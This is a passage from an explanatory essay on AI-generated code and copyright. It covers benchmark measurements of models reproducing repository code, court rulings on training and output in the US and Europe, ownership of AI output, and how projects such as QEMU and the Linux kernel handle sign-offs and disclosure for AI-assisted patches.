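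The comparison between versions may overstate the functional rate, because the later version was also trained on other new code and may simply have become better at programming. It may understate the near-verbatim rate. In one dataset, the earlier version already reproduced 1.2% of functions nearly verbatim and the later version 1.6%, but the comparison counted only 0.5%. Some of the excluded functions were boilerplate, but the earlier version may have copied others from its own training data, and the owners of that code could complain just as much.

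For open-source projects, the near-verbatim rate is generally more relevant than the functional rate, though functional copies are riskier if they also follow the original's structure closely. The functional rate would concern a company that trained a model on its confidential trading rules.

### Rebuilding whole repositories

The largest overlaps come from a study with much bigger tasks. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) tested 13 models on building complete programs. Each of its 186 tasks is based on a public repository, and the median repository has about 7,400 lines. For each task, an engineer, with help from a model, wrote new tests for the repository's main features and a description of everything the tests required. The coding agent received only the description and an empty folder, and had no internet access. A task counted as solved if the finished program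 passed every test.

Because the repositories were public, the models might have seen them in training. The researchers used 12-gram containment to measure how much of the generated code matched the original repository. Their software extracts every sequence of 12 consecutive tokens from both. Containment is the fraction of the generated code's sequences that also appear in the original.

A small example with windows of three tokens shows how this works:

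```
Original:    total = price + tax
Generated:   total = price + fee
```

The generated line has three windows: "total = price", "= price +" and "price + fee". The original contains the first two, so containment is two thirds. If the model had written "total = cost + tax", no window would match and containment would be zero, even though four of the five tokens are the same as in the original. With windows of 12 tokens, copied code could go completely undetected if the model changed every twelfth token.

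The researchers measured containment in one run per model. The share of tasks solved is an average over four runs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
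| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.34% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.51% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.50% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.78% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.60% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 15.83% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.09% | 0 | 0 |

On 30 of the 186 tasks, more than half of the windows in Claude Fable 5's code also occurred in the original repository. On 13 of those tasks, more than three quarters did. Eight other models did not exceed half on any task.

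Some overlap would occur without any copying. Twelve tokens is little more than a line of code, and two programs may share import lines, standard tables or other boilerplate. The description also has to specify the parts of the program that users call, so every model would tend to use the same names for them. But all 13 models worked from the same descriptions, and eight never went above about 33%, so boilerplate and shared names can't easily explain how other models got above 90%. Those models had no internet access, so they most likely reproduced the code from training.

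Models did not have to copy to do well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks with a highest containment of 14.35%, and Fable 5 solved only slightly more. Copying also did not reliably help the models that did it. Fable 5 solved its high-overlap tasks 0.6 percentage points less often than its other tasks, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 solved theirs 9.6 and 5.3 points more often.

It is unclear why the models differ so much, even within one company. Claude Opus 4.6 had no tasks above 50%, while Opus 4.8 had 24. Meta's own model, Muse Spark, had the lowest maximum of all, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study.

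Code that scores below 50% can still be unlawful, because copying a smaller share of a program can infringe copyright, as the OSCAR and rangeCheck cases showed. Code with very high containment may be lawful if the original has a permissive licence and the user keeps its notice.

These findings don't show how often models reproduce existing code in ordinary patches. E2E-SWE encourages models to recall existing code, because they must write a program that already exists from a detailed description of its features, with no surrounding code to adapt to. Most patches change a small part of an existing program. The benchmark is more relevant when someone asks a model to replace an existing library, as in the dispute over the Python library chardet.

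### How much people copy

People also copy code, often without permission. In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, a database meant to cover all public open-source code, for identical files in different projects. They treated the project that had a file first as its source and excluded pairs of projects with the same owner. Of the about 212 million pairs that shared at least ten files, they found a high risk that the copying had broken a licence in 39.4%, even when they gave projects with several licences the benefit of the doubt.

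In most of these cases, the source project had no licence. The owners of such projects keep all rights by default, though many probably don't know or care. Judging by how the researchers later sampled the high-risk pairs, about nine in ten had an unlicensed source, and at most 2% involved copying from a copyleft project into a permissive one.

The study shows only a potential risk of licence violations. The researchers looked for licences in files with "license" in their path, so they could miss one stated elsewhere. They also assigned licences to whole projects, so a project that properly included someone else's library, with its licence in the same folder, could still look like a violation. The study also undercounts copying because it finds only identical files, and would miss a single function pasted from Stack Overflow.

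These numbers can't show whether people or models copy more, because Jahanshahi and colleagues counted pairs of projects, many of which may be private experiments that nobody reviews, while the model studies counted suggestions, functions or tasks. The study does show that unlicensed copying was already common, so AI-assisted code shouldn't be judged as if every line of earlier code had a clear origin. But a contributor may not know that a model has reproduced an existing function, whereas a person who copies ten files generally knows they have done so.

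### Red Hat's claim

In *AI-assisted development and open source*, published before the 2026 studies, Red Hat said it had seen no credible evidence that widely used AI tools "systematically replicate portions of training data" large enough to raise copyright concerns. It accepted that models occasionally replicate such portions, but said the substantiated complaints about Copilot typically involved deliberate attempts to make it copy.

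The earlier measurements mostly fit this. GitHub found very little quotation in normal use, and even prompts built from widely copied functions produced a striking match at most about 2% of the time. A match rate of 2% does not make copying typical behaviour, though whether it is "systematic" is debatable.

E2E-SWE is harder to reconcile with Red Hat's claim. It did not ask the models to recite anything, yet three of them produced code that overlapped with the original by more than half on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks. This is credible evidence that these models copy repeatedly and substantially, at least when they rebuild existing software. Red Hat may still be right about everyday patches, where GitHub's figures suggest a low rate. But GitHub's only detailed count is from 2021, and E2E-SWE suggests that a low rate for one model is a poor guide to the rate for another.

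## What the law says about AI-generated code

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a programmer or project infringes copyright by using code that a model reproduced. Most rulings so far concern the companies that build the models, in disputes over books, song lyrics and photographs. The only American appeals ruling on a coding model, from September 2026, concerned missing copyright notices. Maintainers therefore have to rely on analogies, some of them poor.

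### Training in the United States

To train a model, a company copies files onto its own machines, so it needs either permission or a legal exception. An open-source licence gives permission with conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. If training falls under the fair use exception, the company needs no licence, so it can ignore these conditions and even train on code whose author never offered a licence. Otherwise, the company has to comply with each licence, and it also matters whether the finished model is itself a copy.

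American judges decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. The purpose counts more in the user's favour if it is "transformative", meaning the user does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled largely for AI companies, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the model Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the 13 authors suing it had offered little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful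 because a model can flood the market with competing works, an argument known as market dilution. The authors have since asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

The first appeals ruling went against the AI company. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) concerned Ross, a start-up that sold a search engine for lawyers and trained it on about 25,000 legal memos. Each memo had a question and passages from judicial opinions. The contractors who wrote the memos based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes on Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the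 headnotes for a very similar purpose. In October Ross told the court that it would ask for a rehearing by all the court's judges, as PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases, reported in *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026).

The court stressed that Ross's software was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. Lawyers still expect other litigants to test the ruling's reach soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders.

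The analogy with code is loose because Ross hoped to replace Westlaw, whereas a coding assistant does not replace most of the programs in its training data. It comes closer when somebody uses it to rewrite a particular library. Free-software developers may also find it hard to prove lost sales, unless they sell commercial licences alongside the free one.

The next big ruling may come from New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a decision on fair use. OpenAI had quoted 20 outside briefs in its defence, including one from the US government. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026) told the judge not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey* and argued that AI companies can already buy licences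 for training data.

### Training in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer). Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, if they have lawful access to the material and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it.

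Only Article 4 mentions the exclusive rights in computer programs, so a developer who wants to train on code in Europe has to rely mainly on that article's exception, which lets owners opt out.

For material published online, the owner has to opt out in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg held that an opt-out written in ordinary language on a photo agency's website had not met this standard in 2021, when a non-profit used the agency's pictures to build a dataset. Website operators often use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but on a hosting site such as GitHub, the host controls that file, not the repository's owner. It is also unclear whether a GPL licence file counts as an opt-out, because it sets conditions for redistribution and does not mention mining.

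Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. But the requirement gives a project no way to tell whether a particular function came from a repository whose owner had opted out.

### Why lawful training does not clear the output

Fair use excuses a particular act of copying, so even if training a model is fair use, publishing its output may not be. A programmer may lawfully read every file in a GPL program to learn how it works, but she infringes if she then retypes one of them into a closed product.

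The two June 2025 rulings depended partly on the absence of copied output. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had. In *Kadrey*, experts could not get Meta's model to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. A judge in a case about code might see different evidence, such as the large overlaps that Ding and colleagues found.

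In a pending case, music publishers have asked a judge in California to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by training on them and, separately, in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' summary of its filing, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

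The judge, Eumi Lee, seemed open to some of this at a hearing in October 2026, where she said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

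If Anthropic's second argument is right and the user causes the copying, then a contributor who prompted a model for code is the one who copied, even if he had never heard of the original.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and the OpenAI model it ran on, Codex. The programmers had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, most of which require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the licence text. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without either.

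The plaintiffs' main claim used section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. They did not claim copyright infringement, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, pointed out. This avoided a practical obstacle, because American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source programmers do. Section 1202 also carries statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. In their original complaint, the plaintiffs assumed 3.6 million violations, or $9 billion at the minimum rate.

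The complaint also alleged breach of contract, fraud, unfair competition and violations of privacy law, among other things. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of these claims over two rounds. The dispute then centred on whether section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies. Some courts had reasoned that someone who makes a different work without a notice has not removed the notice from the first work. In June 2024 Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim on this basis and did not let the programmers amend it again.

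In September 2024 he let them appeal this point before the rest of the case went ahead. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) described it as one of the first AI-related questions to reach an appeals court this way. The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal that December (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*, 2025).

Opponents of a strict identicality rule had reason to worry that a company could strip out an author's name, change one variable and escape the law. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined other publishers and the Authors Guild in arguing that the statute's text does not require identical copies. On the other side, EFF reasonably feared that if a missing notice were enough, anybody who wrote something similar to an existing work could face a DMCA claim for not crediting its author, although Congress had never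 created such a general right to credit.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) accepted that the programmers could sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. But it held that they had to allege that somebody removed or altered the copyright management information on a copy of an existing work. By their own account, Copilot generated new works that had never contained that information.

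This moved the argument from how similar the two texts are to what the defendant did. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief for the defendants. But even word-for-word output does not violate section 1202(b) merely because it lacks a notice. The plaintiffs had included examples in their complaint that they called "essentially verbatim".

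The programmers also argued that the companies had removed the notices while preparing the training data, their "input" theory. The court refused to consider it because the programmers had not raised it properly in the lower court, so someone else could still bring it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* gives this procedural failure as the central reason for the result, but the court rejected the output theory on its merits. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling in its lyrics case a day later.

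The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether training on code is fair use or whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, so CCIA's headline that the court had saved AI training overstates the ruling. Two claims for breach of contract also remain. They could matter more to open-source projects than the DMCA claim did, because they may test whether a company that trains on licensed code must meet the licences' conditions.

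The ruling changes little for the author in the calendar example. If Copilot had written the 40 lines, she could not sue GitHub under section 1202(b) just because her notice was missing, but she could still sue the display company for ordinary infringement.

Contributors should be more careful when a model reproduces a copyright notice. If the output starts with someone's name and the text of the GPL, and the contributor deletes them to tidy up the patch, he has removed copyright management information. Section 1202(b) also requires that he knew, or had reason to know, that removing it would help or hide infringement, but he would find it hard to claim ignorance when the notice named another author.

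### When output infringes

Outside the DMCA, a copyright owner has to show that a particular output copied protected expression. In an earlier *Kadrey* ruling, in 2023, Chhabria dismissed the theory that everything Meta's model produced was an unlawful derivative of the books it was trained on. The plaintiffs would have had to show that the output resembled their books. So a model's ordinary, generic code does not become infringing just because a court later finds that the company trained the model unlawfully.

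It is less clear how much originality a short piece of code needs. The *Ross* ruling may help copyright owners. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language, yet the Third Circuit found the headnotes creative enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A short function's purpose similarly limits how it can be written, so a court that followed *Ross* closely might protect more short functions than programmers expect. But courts have a separate body of law for software, which gives considerable weight to these constraints.

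In March 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without evidence of intent, as Help Net Security reported in *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub welcomed the ruling in its *Developer policy update* for protecting platforms that host other people's work. The ruling probably protects open-source projects much less, because they make and distribute copies themselves.

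### Germany and Britain

In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely for GEMA. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court concluded that the model had memorised them. It held that memorised lyrics inside a model's parameters are a copy, even though the parameters are only numbers. The court found that the data-mining exception did not apply, because it covers copies made for analysis, not the lasting storage of whole works. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who typed the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

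A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result about an image model. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about output after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Getty still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The court rejected this claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty later received permission to appeal this point.

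The courts disagreed less than it seems, because the evidence before them differed. The Munich court had seen outputs that matched the lyrics, while Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its pictures. A coding model that can reproduce a GPL function almost word for word looks more like the model in the Munich case. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that model would contain a copy of the function, and anyone who downloaded the model would make another copy.

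The German court held OpenAI responsible rather than the user who had typed a simple request. That ruling gives no defence to a project that later publishes the output, because publishing it is a new act of copying.

### Who owns the output

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the author of a copyrighted work has to be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had named no human author, the courts did not have to decide how much a person using an AI tool must contribute to count as the author.

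The Copyright Office addressed this in a January 2025 report. It concluded that using AI as a tool does not prevent copyright, but that prompts alone do not currently give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the model chooses the expression. Trying many prompts and keeping the best result does not change this. People can own what they themselves contribute, including:

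- their own work, where it remains visible in the output;
- creative changes they make to the output;
- a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated parts.

In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for its text and its arrangement of words and pictures, but not for the individual pictures, which the author had generated with Midjourney. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly selected regions for a model to fill in. That registration covered only the selection and arrangement. The Office had earlier refused to register a prize-winning picture by Jason Allen, who would not disclaim the AI-generated part and said he had used at least 624 prompts. He has challenged the refusal in a Colorado court.

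None of these was about software, but the principle carries over fairly easily. A programmer who writes a module's structure and half its functions, and lets a model complete the rest, owns the parts she wrote. If she rewrites much of the model's code, she owns her changes, provided they are creative and not just corrections. If she asks an agent for "a parser for this file format" and commits the result, she probably owns none of it. She may own the copyright in a long specification she wrote, but this does not make her the author of the code the agent wrote from it.

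The law may differ in other countries. Britain's 1988 copyright act gives the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made the arrangements for creating it, though the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. The same patch could therefore have a copyright owner in Britain but not in the United States.

### Unowned code and licence enforcement

A copyleft licence depends on copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model-railway software, an American appeals court held that someone who breaks an open-source licence's conditions can be liable for copyright infringement. But a person needs no permission to copy code that nobody owns, and so can copy it without accepting the licence's conditions.

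Suppose a video player has 20,000 lines under the GPL, and a model wrote the 3,000-line subtitle module from a few short prompts. A company that puts the whole player into a closed product still copies 17,000 lines that people wrote, so those contributors can enforce the GPL much as before. If the company takes only the subtitle module, the contributors probably have no claim in the United States. If it takes some of both, a court comparing the two programs would set aside the passages no one owns, as it does with public-domain code, and compare the rest. A few AI-assisted patches therefore do little to weaken enforcement, but if contributors leave most of the writing to agents, the project's licence could eventually protect only a small amount of human work.

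Since 2023, the Copyright Office has told applicants for copyright registration to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is more than trivial. A project that registers only when it wants to sue may have to work out, years later, which parts of its code a model wrote. An error in the application can invalidate the registration only if the applicant knew the information was wrong.

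Disclosure lines would help with this, but someone looking for code to take could also search the history for "Assisted-by" and concentrate on those commits. They would learn little from the line alone, because it does not usually record how much of the code the contributor rewrote. A project that cares about enforcement would also want to keep evidence of human editing, such as earlier drafts or the review discussion.

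Permissive projects have less to lose, since their licences mainly require credit. A company that took only an unowned module could leave out the notice, which might annoy the maintainers but would rarely cost them money. The loss is greater for companies that publish code under the GPL and sell exceptions to customers who want to keep their own code closed. Those customers have less reason to pay for code they could take for free.

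### What a maintainer can rely on

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have sued an open-source project over an AI-assisted contribution. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A programmer whose function was copied may never notice, and if she asks a volunteer project to remove the code, it will often do so. Disputes with companies that ship the code may end in private settlements.

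An American maintainer can be fairly confident that AI-assisted code is not unlawful just because a model wrote it. The *GitHub* ruling also makes a DMCA claim over a missing notice unlikely to succeed in the western states unless somebody removed one, though courts elsewhere may disagree. If a patch closely matches somebody's protected code, the maintainer should assume that ordinary copyright law applies and that the project needs a licence for it, whatever happens in the training cases.

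No court seems to have decided whether a model's training on a program counts as access to that program by the person using the model, and this is the biggest gap in the law for contributors. If it does count, contributors may have to rebut a presumption of copying, usually without being able to inspect the training data. The lyrics case against Anthropic may resolve, at least in that court, whether the user or the company does the copying, but it is unlikely to resolve what legal obligations a project has when it merges the model's output.

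## Signing off on AI-assisted patches

Courts may take years to settle what obligations a project takes on when it merges a model's output, but contributors to projects that use the DCO have to decide now whether they can sign off on AI-assisted patches. A patch series that Torvalds posted in October 2026 is a good test case. It addresses a slowdown in Linux that occurs when many processors read the same file at once and compete for the same piece of memory. Several developers had tried to fix this over the years, with mixed results.

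According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Torvalds said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the benchmarks himself and saw a 23-fold speed-up in a synthetic test. On 13 October he submitted the work as ten patches.

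### Three clauses, one patch

Under clause (a), Torvalds would certify that he created the series "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file. The first claim is fairly easy to make, because the clause sets no minimum contribution and does not require authorship in the copyright sense. Torvalds chose the problem and directed the agent's work, so most programmers would say he created part of the series. Someone who typed "fix this bug" and forwarded the result would have a weaker case.

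The second half depends on what is in the code. If nobody owns the copyright in the new lines, no owner can object to Torvalds submitting them, although he has no copyright in them to license. Red Hat points out that source files have always mixed protected and unprotected material, and that a licence only ever applied to the protected part. It finds files written entirely by AI harder to deal with, and thinks a copyright notice may be inappropriate until people have changed the file enough to hold copyright in some of it.

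If the model reproduced somebody's protected code, Torvalds has the right to submit it only if its licence allows that. Otherwise his certification is false, because clause (a) has no exception for honest mistakes. The risk is probably small for this series. It changes an existing program, where models seem to copy less, and if the model did copy something, it was most likely an earlier attempt at the same fix. Kernel developers post their patches publicly and normally sign them off under the kernel's licence, so copying one might leave its author uncredited but would probably not bring in an incompatible licence. Still, Torvalds can't tell whether code was copied just by reading it.

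Clause (b) covers work based on earlier work under a suitable licence. It fits the parts of the series that modify existing kernel files, since their licence is known, but it fits the model's new lines badly. If those lines are not based on any particular earlier work, the clause doesn't apply. If they are based on one that Torvalds can't identify, he has no idea what its licence is. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" allows for a mistaken belief about a licence, but it is a stretch to apply it to a signer who has no belief at all. And if the lines count as based on all the training data, nobody could sign, because that data usually includes code with no licence or an incompatible one.

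The first person in the chain cannot use clause (c), because it requires that "some other person" certified the patch, and a model is not a person and has certified nothing. Everyone afterwards can use the clause as normal. Torvalds has since handed the series to Kiryl Shutsemau, another kernel developer. If Torvalds signed it, Shutsemau could pass it on unchanged under (c), or edit it and sign under (b).

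So the first signer has to rely mainly on clause (a), at least for the new code. Whether that is legitimate depends on whether using a model is more like using a tool or receiving code from a stranger.

### QEMU's ban

The developers of QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, took the second view. In November 2023, Daniel Berrangé proposed in *docs* that the project reject any contribution that included AI-generated code. He argued that a contributor has to "fully understand the origins and license" of a patch to satisfy the DCO, which is hard when users can't see the training data or how the model works. His draft policy stated that it was not "currently possible" to comply with clauses (b) or (c) for most AI-generated code, and did not discuss clause (a).

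Berrangé described himself as "anti-risk" and not inherently against AI tools. He wrote that everyone knew the tools existed, so QEMU was tacitly accepting their output by staying silent. He gave little weight to vendors' assurances that users could choose any licence for the output, because the vendors had a conflict of interest.

The proposal then stalled for more than a year. When Markus Armbruster (2025), in *docs*, asked why, Berrangé said he was concerned that the proposal might go too far in interpreting the DCO. Armbruster thought the text was basically fine but softened it. He replaced the claim that compliance was impossible with a statement that it was "unclear" how contributors could comply, and added that the project was "not willing or able to accept the legal risks". He also argued that relaxing a strict policy later would be easier than tightening a loose one. QEMU adopted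 the policy in June 2025.

The adopted text, Berrangé's *docs*, rules out any contribution that reviewers know or suspect contains AI output. Contributors may still use AI to research algorithms or find bugs, provided they keep its output out of the patch. According to the text, training only on open-source code would not solve the problem, because the code would still come under many different licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's.

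Michael Tsirkin, another QEMU developer, asked who would do the suspecting, and whether the rule was "draconian". Berrangé replied that he meant cases where a reviewer sees obvious signs of AI output that the contributor has not declared. In practice, reviewers catch careless contributors but will usually miss someone who tidies up the model's code before sending it.

### Mechanical changes

Contributors could ask for an exception to the ban from the start, but they had to show that the licence and copyright status of their tool's output was clear, which nearly required them to settle the question that had led to the ban.

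Tsirkin wanted a broader exception for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. He argued that if a developer changes how a function is called and has a model update all its callers, only the original change is expressive and the rest has nothing to do with copyright. Kevin Wolf objected that older tools could already do this reliably. Stefan Hajnoczi replied that describing the change to a model in plain language was easier than working out the search patterns those tools need.

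In September 2025, Paolo Bonzini (2025) formally proposed the idea in *docs/code-provenance*. His proposal would have allowed AI for mechanical changes where "there is reasonably only one way to implement the change". He argued that the choice of tool should not affect whether contributors can sign off on an edit they could have made by hand or with another program. This also makes sense legally, because copyright protects little in lines that every competent programmer would write the same way.

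Bonzini's draft encouraged contributors to supply their prompts and to keep AI-written and human-written code in separate commits. It also advised maintainers to get a second opinion and not to use the exception for their own patches. Under QEMU's policy, a sign-off already covered the whole patch, including any AI-generated parts, so anyone who used an exception would have been responsible for the result.

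Peter Maydell was unenthusiastic, because the existing rule was simple and did not require contributors or reviewers to judge which uses were safe. Bonzini agreed in principle but thought the ban worked only as an honour code. He wrote that it could not keep AI-generated code out and "only tells you who is to blame". Nobody can tell whether a model, a script or a person made a mechanical change, so contributors under a flat ban could easily use a model and not disclose it. He expected fewer hidden violations if the project gave people a way to be honest, though he was willing to drop the idea if others disagreed. QEMU revised its policy in 2026.

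### Red Hat's reply

Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, and Richard Fontana, the lawyer who had looked into who wrote the DCO, gave Red Hat's answer to projects like QEMU. Without naming QEMU, they addressed the view that nobody can legitimately sign off on AI-assisted code because it may contain undisclosed material.

Wright and Fontana argued that nobody had ever interpreted the DCO to require every line to be a human developer's personal creative expression. Developers routinely sign off on patches that contain lines too ordinary for copyright. In Wright and Fontana's view, "the real point of the DCO is responsibility". Someone who signs off is expressing a belief that they may submit the code, and maintainers can expect that person to have done some due diligence. Wright and Fontana thought that disclosure, human oversight and, where possible, tools that check for similar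 code could make AI-assisted patches "entirely compatible with the spirit of the DCO".

Wright and Fontana also compared the worry about AI-assisted code to cautious companies' long-held fear that open-source projects contained "laundered" code, meaning copyrighted material that a contributor had slipped in under undisclosed terms. They said those fears had turned out to be unfounded, but still thought that a project's decision to ban AI-assisted code deserved respect.

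Red Hat acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in AI's success, the kind of conflict Berrangé had warned about. But its employees do not all share one view. Berrangé and Armbruster both worked on the QEMU ban from Red Hat email addresses.

### Which reading fits the certificate

QEMU and Red Hat both read something into the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) that is not there. QEMU's policy says that contributors must "fully understand the copyright and license status" of what they submit, but the DCO has no such requirement, and clause (b) clearly accepts less. Red Hat describes a contributor who *believes* they have the right to submit the code, but clause (a) requires them to certify that they have it.

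Wright and Fontana also argued against requiring personal expression in every line, which QEMU had not demanded. Berrangé had objected that nobody could tell which licence a model's output came under. On either reading, a routine line that nobody owns is harmless, but a copied function under an incompatible licence is a problem.

Past practice supports Red Hat's position. Torvalds never meant sign-offs to prove authorship, and kernel developers have long signed off on changes made with tools such as Coccinelle, which applies the same edit across many files. But the precedent only partly applies to AI, because Coccinelle follows a rule that the developer supplies, while a model can add text that came from neither the developer nor the existing program.

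The comparison with laundered code is weaker than it seems. Lawsuits over laundered code have been rare even though unlicensed copying between public projects appears to be common, which suggests that owners seldom sue. That is reassuring for a project, but it does not make a contributor's certificate of origin true.

A person can truthfully sign an AI-assisted patch under clause (a) if it contains nobody else's protected code, or only code whose licence allows the submission. They have good grounds for believing this about a mechanical change or a small fix deep inside a driver. Their grounds are poor if an agent has written a whole library from a detailed description of an existing one, because Ding and colleagues found heavy overlap on this kind of task. In that case, the signer should compare the new library with the existing one before signing.

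QEMU's ban treated these cases alike, which is too strict as an interpretation of the DCO. The ban is easier to defend as a decision by maintainers who did not want to assess the risk of each patch, and Armbruster's edits moved the text towards that rationale.

### The kernel's rules

Linux kernel developers chose rules much closer to Red Hat's position. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding a sign-off because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An agent may find a bug and write, test and commit a fix, but a person must send it. The December 2025 patch *docs* directly instructed language models to read the rules before contributing.

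This makes clear who is responsible for a mistake, but does little to help the submitter avoid one. A careful reviewer can find errors in code, but can't tell where it came from unless they recognise it. Within days of Torvalds posting his series, reviewers had found a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which processor acts first. They could find it by examining the code, but a function copied from another program might have looked fine.

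A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to be open about how they made a patch when a tool created a meaningful amount of its content. It exempts things like spelling corrections, identifier completion and variable renaming. Contributors should name the tools they used and the parts of the patch those tools affected, and include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code.

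Individual maintainers can then decide whether to treat the patch like any other, give it extra scrutiny, ask how the model was trained, or reject it outright. A maintainer who shares Berrangé's worries could therefore apply a policy like QEMU's to one part of the kernel.

### The rise and fall of "Assisted-by"

For most of 2026, the kernel also asked for a disclosure line in the commit message. Its format changed several times:

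| Date | Format |
|---|---|
| August 2025 (draft) | `Assisted-by: AGENT-MODEL-VERSION TOOL1 TOOL2` |
| December 2025 (draft, later adopted) | `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]` |
| July 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM`, optionally followed by other tools |
| October 2026 | Requirement dropped |

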